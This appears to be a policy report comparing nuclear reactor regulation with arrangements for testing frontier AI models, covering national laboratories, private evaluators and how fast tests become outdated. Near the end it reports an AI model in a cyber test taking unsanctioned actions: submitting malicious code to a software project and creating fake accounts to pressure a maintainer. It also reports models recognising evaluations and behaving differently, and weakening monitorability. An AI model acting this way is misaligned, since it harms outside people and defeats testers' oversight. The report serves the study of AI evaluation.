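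The test came about thirteen years after the AEC had first hoped to have the reactor ready, and its purpose had changed. The original plan was to let the core melt and study what happened, but that idea had lost support during the arguments of the 1960s. Researchers now wanted to check whether computer codes could predict how the cooling water would behave. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* explains that regulators could use reliable codes to assess designs for full-size plants.

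That exercise cost more than a quarter of what the AEC expected to spend on all its reactor safety research in 1966, before allowing for inflation. A regulator can't justify keeping its own reactor for such occasional tests. AI evaluators, by contrast, can reuse much of their equipment from one model to the next.

The NRC has also used outside specialists in its large studies of accident risk, including one that the AEC had commissioned from a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laboratories still have conflicts of interest after the breakup, because they belong to the department that promotes nuclear power. The law lets the NRC hire a laboratory despite a conflict that can't be removed, if the NRC can justify it.

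### What separation did and didn't fix

According to the NRC's history, the new agency's safety judgements were less likely to be overridden for the sake of developing nuclear power. Although an agency's account of its own independence deserves some caution, this claim follows from the Act, which gave the NRC the final say on regulation and put reactor development under a different agency.

But an independent regulator can still focus on the wrong kind of accident. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. The AEC and the NRC had assumed that the most likely cause of a loss of cooling water was a break in a large pipe, but at Three Mile Island the cause was a valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced its flow to a trickle.

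The long dispute about emergency cooling had dealt mainly with whether the equipment would work, and hadn't prepared the NRC for operators who would turn the equipment down. More experiments on pipe breaks wouldn't have helped much. AI testers could make a similar mistake by measuring one route to harm carefully while paying little attention to how people use the model.

The accident also raised questions too urgent for a research contract. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode, and told his staff to investigate immediately. Headlines warned of an explosion while they worked, and about 144,000 people left the area over five days. The NRC then concluded that there wasn't enough oxygen in the vessel for the hydrogen to burn. It might have avoided some of the alarm if it had been able to work this out sooner.

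After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC put much more emphasis on human factors. The reactor's containment had held, very little radioactive iodine had escaped, and later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But public support for nuclear power fell, and the NRC and the industry both lost credibility.

### The Department of Energy's new reactors

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300). The agency had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, says the aim is to make the NRC's work faster, more efficient and more consistent.

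Another order, 14301, set a goal of getting three new reactors to criticality, the point at which a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. The companies would get their authorisation from the Department of Energy, as the American Nuclear Society's *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* explains.

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline. Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy achieved this in June, and Aalo Atomics followed. Oklo's reactor became the fifth on 5 August, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

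This was very fast by the standards of the nuclear industry. But at least three of the reactors reached criticality at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm that the fuel and controls behave as the designers calculated, but it provides little evidence of how the reactor would cope with years of operation at full power, or with the kind of accident that LOFT was built to study.

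The Department of Energy used its own staff to review the reactors. Seventeen staff from its Office of Environmental Management, which mainly cleans up old nuclear sites, took part in the readiness reviews for the first four reactors. Other staff checked that the companies' safety documents were good enough before an official approved them, according to the department.

These reviewers worked for a department that had promised the president results by a particular day, though they may have done their job well, and many presumably knew nuclear facilities from their normal work. According to a Department of Energy announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright celebrated afterwards that the department had delivered four reactors when Trump had asked for three. The AEC's regulators had been in a similar position, because their superiors were responsible for safety and also wanted more reactors.

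The 1974 Act always left the Department of Energy responsible for the safety of its own activities, so its approval of research reactors is not new. But the builders and locations have changed. In June 2026, Valar's reactor in Utah became the first that the department had authorised outside a national laboratory, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Oklo's reactor is at the company's own site in Texas.

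These projects fall near the Act's boundary between research and commercial demonstration. Congress gave the NRC authority over the department's demonstration reactors when they generate power for a utility or are used to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The department can treat a small test as research, but the companies presumably hope to sell reactors based on what they learn, so the distinction is hard to draw.

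### From a test reactor to a commercial licence

A company still needs an NRC licence for a commercial reactor. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants support their applications with analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC has completed under Order 14300.

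The order said the NRC should look only at risks created by the new commercial use, and shouldn't revisit those that either department had already addressed. The NRC's published rule does not go that far. It requires applicants to show how the earlier authorisation meets the NRC's requirements and to address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The NRC says it will still evaluate safety independently.

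It makes sense for the NRC to reuse the department's data. It has relied on the department's laboratories for half a century, and repeating a good experiment because another agency paid for it would be wasteful. Reusing the department's conclusions is riskier. An NRC reviewer who checks the measurements can discover that the department misread them, but one who accepts that the department has dealt with the problem could approve a commercial licence based on the same mistake.

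An AI regulator that relied on tests by UK AISI or its American counterpart would need to make the same distinction. It could use their transcripts and scores without accepting their view of whether a model was safe enough.

The NRC also has less protection from the president than the 1974 Act seemed to provide. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a commissioner. The remaining commissioners now have reason to wonder whether they could be dismissed for resisting the White House.

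In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought it might be the agency's most consequential in a generation. On 9 November the NRC issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026). It was the first permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled design.

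The 1974 split has survived for commercial reactors. The NRC still grants the licences, and its staff don't work for the energy secretary. But for some new designs, the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, now also approves the first reactor, and the company can use that approval to support its application for a commercial licence. This brings back part of the old arrangement at the stage when people know least about a design. The effect on safety will depend on whether NRC reviewers are willing, and allowed, to reopen questions the department has already answered.

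## The case for contracting national laboratories

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had no national laboratories of its own for half a century because it can order work from other organisations' laboratories. Some people want to test AI the same way. Checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires weapons experts with security clearances, buildings where they can discuss secrets, and powerful computers. The United States already pays for all of these at its national laboratories, so a small agency could use them without building its own.

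An AI agency would find it hard to match the size of the national laboratories' staff. According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill collected in the AGORA database, the department's 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, with long experience in computing and machine learning. An agency might need a nerve-agent chemist for three weeks a year. It would struggle to recruit one for so little work, and the chemist's skills would fade in the other 49 weeks. A laboratory can lend the agency a chemist and give her other work for the rest of the year.

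### What a sponsoring agreement does

Most of these laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC does research for the government, but a university, nonprofit or company runs it. Twelve agencies sponsor a total of 41 FFRDCs, according to Gallo's report for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). The model dates from the Second World War, when the government wanted scientists it couldn't easily hire as civil servants. Many federal limits on pay and hiring still don't apply to FFRDC staff.

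The federal purchasing rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets an FFRDC see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor couldn't. In return, the centre must work objectively, avoid organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. This arrangement would suit AI testing, where the same team might need both a developer's unreleased model and a classified account of how attackers work.

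Each FFRDC has a written agreement with its sponsor, which can last up to five years and be renewed by the sponsor after a review. Some relationships last much longer. Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Each agreement must set out the FFRDC's purpose and whether it may work for anyone else, and if so for whom. It must also bar the FFRDC from competing with companies for most federal contracts.

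Supporters think these limits protect a laboratory from pressure from AI developers. A private evaluator that depends on developers' fees has to worry that a harsh report will lose it the next job, whereas a laboratory funded by the government can still pay its staff if a developer is unhappy with its findings.

But the rules don't guarantee this. Under *Sponsoring agreements*, the relevant section of the purchasing rules, an agreement can allow the FFRDC to work for profit-making companies. The ban on competing for federal contracts doesn't have to cover the rest of the organisation that runs the FFRDC. A university could therefore take research money from a developer while its laboratory tests that developer's model. The general duty to avoid conflicts of interest might rule this out, but a sponsor that wants to prevent it should prohibit it in the agreement.

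### Laboratories as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes a formal role for FFRDCs under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that set up the classified cyber threshold. The federation, a think tank, objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

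The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already know the agencies involved. The FFRDC would assess the model, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

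This divides the work much as the NRC does, but the federation mostly wants a second opinion, which is closer to the French argument for keeping IRSN separate from the regulator. However, an FFRDC funded by the Defense Department is a fairly weak check on the National Security Agency, because the agency is part of that department.

The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because these FFRDCs already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. However, Congress limits how many staff-years of work the department can buy from its FFRDCs each year. Gallo cites a 2018 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the department wanted significantly more than the limit allowed and had to postpone some work to later years. Assessments can't be postponed that long, because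 under the order the government can ask for a model for only up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners.

Congress could raise the limit or exempt AI testing from it. Another agency could also order the tests, since the limit doesn't cover work these FFRDCs do for other agencies.

### A testing programme in the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put AI testing in the Department of Energy, which sponsors most of the national laboratories. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would offer classified tests, use red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and arrange independent assessments where feasible.

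Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would have far stronger access than CAISI has under its voluntary agreements.

Under the bill, however, a developer that took part and handed over what the secretary asked for could release its model whatever the tests found. The department would report the risks to the developer, and within 360 days it would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

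The bill does not mention the national laboratories. It would be odd for the secretary not to use them, but the secretary could also hire civil servants or private firms. The bill therefore supports giving the job to the Energy Department more clearly than it supports contracting the laboratories.

Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025. A year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on "their AI bill", which may not be this one because they have written more than one together. If Congress does not pass S. 2938 before its term ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

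The department's laboratories have already done some work of this kind. In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a project to measure how much a model could help experts and novices with biological tasks in a real laboratory. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, to assess whether its models could reveal dangerous nuclear information. Weapons specialists were well placed to help with both projects. But the developers were partners in the work, so the projects provide little evidence of how a laboratory would behave as an independent assessor.

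### Private evaluators

An agency can also get help from a company. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone who wants to poison people, whereas many earlier tests used openly harmful requests.

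Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. Scale also checked whether the models recognised the danger, and their ratings of it often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

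The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had experience of building tests. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government itself had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Supporters of contracting national laboratories want the same division of work, with a laboratory in Scale's place.

Fenkell also said that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other subjects. That may be true now that the two sides have done it once, but DualChem came out 20 months after they announced their partnership.

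The biggest difference between a national laboratory and a company is who else they work for. Scale builds testing systems for companies as well as governments, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of it in 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem. But if CAISI relied on Scale to judge a Meta model, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether anyone independent had checked the result. An FFRDC has to avoid such conflicts as a condition of its status, while an agency has to negotiate similar protection with each private partner.

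The conflict can be greater when developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Several American proposals would have private "independent verification organisations" check developers against set criteria, usually under a government licence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly the idea has spread. In September 2026, California created a system for designating such organisations, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department.

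Kalkar and colleagues warn that a developer that hires its own evaluator controls the terms, including how much the evaluator can see and how long it has. They want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate, which a government contract already does.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for private auditors. They think it would be risky to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise, capacity and agility. To keep auditors honest, they would require disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a gap before people move between auditing and the industry. These auditors would examine a whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety, and a weapons laboratory has no special advantage in most of that work.

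### What other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who audits nine industries, eight in the United States and one in the EU. They split each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, then compared the public body's share of the work with the nature of the industry and its risks.

They scored seven factors as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). Four make up what they call "criticality": how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The other three are how concentrated the market is, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. The table gives the average score across all seven factors and the steps in which the public body takes part.

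| What the auditors check | Average score | Public body's part |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Medical software | 2.29 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | Develops, collects and judges |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two of the three |
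| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Develops only |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Develops only |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Develops only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Develops only |

The pattern is very neat, but the scores are rough. Stein and colleagues estimated how uncertain a risk was from the length of international standards and the share of them still being written, and measured public attention by counting Google News results. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of different factors.

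The score for advanced AI could only be given as a range, from 1.7 to 2.86. That range runs from below the score for power grids to above the score for nuclear plants, so a government can't decide what to do from the scores alone. The range has probably narrowed since 2024. The low end was partly due to how few rules then restricted information about AI models, but the United States now has a classified threshold for the models' cyber abilities.

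Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, especially those that concern national security and need deep access to a model. These include "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings. Private firms, under public supervision, would do most audits of a company's management and security, as well as simpler tests that only use a model's answers.

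This advice only partly supports the case for laboratories, because for the most critical tests the paper accepts both public bodies and outside experts appointed by a public body. A national laboratory would qualify, but so would UK AISI or a well-chosen private firm.

The study also didn't measure whether any of the nine systems worked well. It assumed that a system tends to work when the auditor suits the risk. The table can't show whether governments do more of the checking in dangerous industries because this makes those industries safer or because voters expect it after an accident.

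### Who should write which test

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, offers a framework for deciding who should write each test. The framework covers four arrangements: a government institute writes the test alone, writes it with contracted experts, funds someone else to write it, or leaves it to the developer. It builds on the work of Stein, who is also a co-author, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings.

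The government first asks who could write the test, given the skills, money, security clearances and access to the model that the work requires. It then asks which of those candidates should write it, considering how quickly each could work, how independent each is, and whether the government could tell if the finished test was bad.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples:

- One test checks whether a model gives detailed instructions for making advanced biological weapons. It may need classified information and deep access to the model, so government bodies should write it themselves.
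- Another measures how much a model helps people who are using unclassified biological information. It needs biologists but probably no secrets, so the government should fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to write tests that it can verify.
- The third looks for help with cyberattacks using only the model's answers. Plenty of experts work outside government and most of the information is unclassified, so they give the same advice.

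They warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, even in biology. A test can check whether a model is good at finding out why an experiment failed, for example, without revealing anything secret. This weakens the argument for contracting laboratories, whose cleared staff and secure buildings are valuable only for the tests that need them.

When a test needs a national laboratory's help, contracting one looks most like the arrangement in which the institute and outside experts write the test together. Thurnherr and colleagues say this arrangement brings in specialist skills and can still allow access to classified information, but takes a lot of coordination.

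### Can the agency still judge the work?

An agency that sends its technical work to a laboratory may eventually stop being an intelligent customer. The danger is greater with AI because writing a test is hard to separate from interpreting its results. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator may need to know a great deal about how a test was developed to understand what a score means.

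Supporters can reply that the rules require an agency to make sure it has the expertise to review an FFRDC's performance before setting one up. The NRC also keeps its own reviewers.

The record on supervision is mixed, though, and Gallo reports opposite criticisms of two departments. In 2022 the GAO found that the Defense Department office that runs the FFRDC programme didn't receive yearly information on its centres' performance. Three think tanks argued in 2013 that the Energy Department employed hundreds of people to second-guess laboratory managers, which slowed the work and raised its cost. Together these criticisms suggest that supervising a laboratory takes judgement, which adding supervisors doesn't necessarily provide.

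An agency can keep that judgement by doing some of the testing itself. Its staff could work alongside the laboratory's on each new test, then repeat a few runs on their own. They would learn what can go wrong, and the laboratory would know that the agency might find its mistakes.

The agency would also need a second supplier. In 2004 Los Alamos closed for seven months after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. An agency that relied on one laboratory could fail to test several important models during a similar closure.

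### Laboratories with ties to developers

National laboratories aren't always as independent of AI companies as their supporters suggest. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for national laboratory scientists to use. A laboratory that depends on a developer's model for its research might hesitate to report a finding that would lead the government to restrict that model. Scientists who work with a company's engineers every week may also come to trust them too readily.

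Outside work is normal at these laboratories too. At its Office of Science laboratories, the Energy Department requires a special review of work for other agencies and private organisations only when that work exceeds a limit based on the laboratory's operating budget. Critics of FFRDCs have complained for decades about "mission creep", where laboratories expand into new subjects and find new customers. A laboratory that wants to grow would have a reason to say that AI needs more testing, whatever its results.

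Supporters reply that using a product is different from having a financial stake in it. Government testers also use AI models, and would be worse at their jobs if they didn't. A laboratory also has many sources of work and can usually switch to another company's model, so losing one developer's favour would hurt it much less than it would hurt a small private evaluator.

That seems right for most scientists, but less so for a team whose main project is a partnership with the developer it is assessing. The sponsor could keep such teams out of the assessment, bar the laboratory from paid work for any developer whose models it tests, and publish any remaining ties. Gallo notes that in 2019 the GAO found suitable conflict-of-interest policies at all five Defense Department centers that specialise in studies and analysis. Such rules are therefore workable, though people may not always follow them.

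### Knowing the hazard but not the model

Laboratory experts may understand weapons much better than they understand AI. A chemist can recognise a dangerous answer but may have no experience of elicitation, the skill of drawing out what a model can do, so her poor prompts could lead her to conclude wrongly that the model is harmless.

The Federation of American Scientists says in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that no existing FFRDC meets the Commerce Department's need for broad evaluation of frontier models. One of its examples is the Software Engineering Institute, which concentrates on defence. The federation's October proposal names the same institute as a possible assessor. The two positions are compatible because the executive order deals only with cyber abilities, which the institute knows well. But an agency couldn't assume that the institute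 would be equally good at testing for biological risks or for models that deceive their users.

The federation earlier proposed a new FFRDC for AI that CAISI would oversee. A small version would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the federation pointed to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. But recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, and a new one would lack the laboratory model's main attraction, its existing staff and buildings.

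Combining teams would be quicker. CAISI or UK AISI could supply people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and a weapons laboratory could supply people who know which answers matter. DualChem came from a similar partnership. The arrangement would still need a government institute with strong AI researchers of its own, so laboratories could expand what such an institute can do but couldn't replace it.

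## Keeping up with new models

A weapons laboratory and a government institute could design a good test together and still finish after the developer has replaced the model. Nuclear regulators seldom have this problem, because reactor designs change slowly. British regulators spent about five years, from January 2017 to February 2022, assessing the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. The NRC accepted an application for NuScale's small reactor in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020. Its review of a later version took 22 months. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC must now decide on new reactors within 18 months.

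AI tests take days or weeks. UK AISI planned two weeks at most for its light tests and several for its heaviest, and the US review lasts up to 30 days. A reactor may run for sixty years, so its owner can put up with a long review, such as the HPR1000's, which lasted about five years. Few AI models stay at the frontier for even one year. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

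### How far models move while a test waits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as how long human experts take on tasks that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

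A test that takes *d* months to arrive will therefore be used on models with about 2^(d/3.6) times the time horizon of those it was designed for. Suppose an official orders a set of eight-hour tasks because the best models can do two-hour tasks about half the time. If the tasks arrive a year later, the best models will have a time horizon of about 20 hours and will probably complete most of the set.

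Buying a test can use up a lot of that time. For larger contracts, Britain's Procurement Act 2023 normally gives bidders at least 25 days, even when the whole process is electronic. The buyer must then wait eight working days after announcing the winner before signing. Together, these periods take at least 35 days, not counting the time needed to write the specification or read the bids. The table compares this with some other delays.

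| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Longest that AISI planned for its light tests | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | Longest US review before trusted partners get a model | 1.2 times |
| 35 days | Legal minimum for an ordinary British tender | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | A test specified a year before use | 10 times |
| 18 months | Setting up a recent FFRDC | 32 times |
| 20 months | From the announcement of Scale's partnership with the US center to the publication of DualChem | 47 times |

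Models don't improve much in 30 days, so a 30-day review can work if the test is ready when the model arrives. But an agency that starts an ordinary tender on the day it gets the model will still be choosing a supplier when the review period ends.

The tenfold figure is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10%, yearly growth would be between 8 and 13 times. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

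Tenfold growth is harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For an AI, tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past 30 minutes, so another tenfold increase would be a big change in ability.

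Progress in other subjects may also be slower. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models more easily. A test of how well models help with laboratory biology might therefore stay useful for longer than the table suggests. AISI's own estimate for cyber tasks in May was a doubling every five months, or about a fivefold increase per year.

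Some critics think METR's measure has little to do with real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times the task length that OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

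Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a 20-hour horizon with 20 hours of useful office work. It is less reassuring about tests that take a long time to prepare, because a test is also a tidy task with a clear answer and could become too easy for models before they are reliable at messier work. Even if the true doubling time were twice METR's, a test specified a year ahead would be used on models with about three times the horizon its designers expected.

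### How long a test lasts

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes a more relaxed view in its plan for funding the US center. It expects that the center's evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". The center could hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other jobs, such as running the tests.

FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by Epoch AI, became outdated much faster. When its top tier, which was intended to be extremely hard, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. About fourteen months later, in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

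METR's tasks had a similar problem. By March 2026, about a year after METR introduced its time-horizon measure, Cotra, who works at METR, described the task suite as nearly saturated. METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An official would have learned very little from this about whether the model could do a day's work or a week's. METR published results on much longer tasks in November 2026.

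These examples don't completely refute IFP. A mathematics test stops distinguishing between the best models once they reach its maximum score, but a safety test may only need to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model can give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, the government doesn't need a harder question to know that it should be concerned. It can also keep using the old test on smaller models and models whose weights anyone can download, which may reach the threshold later.

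DualChem also held up better than one might expect from the arithmetic. When it was finally released, even the best model answered only about two-thirds of its questions correctly. A chemistry test can evidently stay useful despite a long delay if it is hard enough at the start.

But IFP's prediction seems too optimistic for AISI's cyber tests, which were nearly too easy for the best models by May. IFP also says that eliciting a model's capabilities takes experimentation, so even a test whose questions never change needs new work for each model.

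Keeping test data from developers can keep a test useful for longer, because their models are less likely to have learned the answers in training. NIST launched a separate evaluation programme in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Secrecy won't help once models can solve the problems without having seen them.

Replacing a test also takes longer as the tasks get longer. Suppose an agency wants two experts to attempt each of 50 tasks, so that it can compare the model with people, and each task takes 32 hours. That would take 3,200 hours of expert time, or eight weeks for a team of ten working full time. If the next test needed tasks twice as long, the same team would need sixteen weeks. The agency could use fewer tasks or estimate the times, but that would make its results less certain.

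AI might eventually help design tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", whereas those of a year earlier were clearly below it. For now, an agency should assume that it needs people to design its tests, but signing a five-year contract on that assumption would be unwise.

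The test environment can also become outdated. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time of its July 2026 incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) has since done extensive work on its security, sandboxing and monitoring, and internet access is no longer standard. The set-up had been acceptable for weaker models but had become hazardous, although the task itself might still have been a good one.

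### When the model suspects a test

Testers also have to deal with models that consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in AISI's pre-deployment tests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

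A tester could measure this by running the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model behaves the same way in both, whether it recognises a test matters less. If it is more careful in the obvious test, that test's result overstates how careful it is in ordinary work. Using two versions at least doubles the number of runs, and somebody has to keep the "ordinary work" version convincing as models get better at recognising tests.

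Rost (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs wouldn't solve the problem. Paired tests can't prove that the convincing version fooled the model, but they would still give a better estimate than a single test that the model probably recognised.

In May 2026 AISI set out how AI systems might become harder to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's specialists had to update their expectations within seven months. A supplier working to a specification written in May might have spent that time testing for the wrong things.

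### Staff, frameworks and task orders

An agency with its own testers can start work as soon as it gets access to a model. Its staff can also change a test halfway through if they notice something odd, without having to amend a contract. Both an integrated regulator and a separate technical body have this advantage, so a government has little reason to prefer one over the other for speed.

A separate body needs a request from the regulator, and the regulator needs time to read its opinion. But the two could agree in advance that certain models will always get certain tests, so that the body could start without waiting for a request. Separation would then add perhaps a few days. France's old system, in which ASN sent IRSN questions about each case, would be too slow if officials drafted every question from scratch after a model arrived.

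Standing staff can still be overwhelmed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in two years, an average of more than one a month, and developers don't space their releases evenly. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish results some time after a model's release or skip a model. If a government team skipped a model, it might miss one that poses serious risks.

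Framework contracts can provide extra people for busy periods. A list like ONR's lets an agency avoid a full tender, but even a small competition among the listed firms could take up much of a 30-day review. The agency should therefore settle prices, security checks and conflict-of-interest rules beforehand, and pay some firms to keep people available. It could then ask for ten more testers on Monday and have a reasonable chance of getting them that week.

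Laboratories are likely to be slowest when each job needs a new order. The NRC has to fit its jobs around a laboratory's other work, which is reasonable for an experiment that takes years to prepare, but an AI tester needs the relevant chemist within a week. A standing order that reserved some of the chemist's time would solve much of the problem, though the agency would have to pay for weeks when it had no model to examine. The developer would also need to approve the laboratory's access before the review began.

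Laboratories are more useful before a new model arrives. IFP expects the US center to develop tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons with departments that already have the expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security. The UK government reports that its National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. The chemistry of nerve agents doesn't change with each new model, so a laboratory can spend a year deciding which steps in making one are hardest. The institute's own staff can then test whether the latest model helps with those steps.

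### Testing models before anyone announces a release

Most of these timetables are set by working backwards from a release, which makes sense if the danger is misuse by the public. But developers also use strong models internally, including to develop the next ones. A test triggered by release would miss a model that a developer used internally for months or never released.

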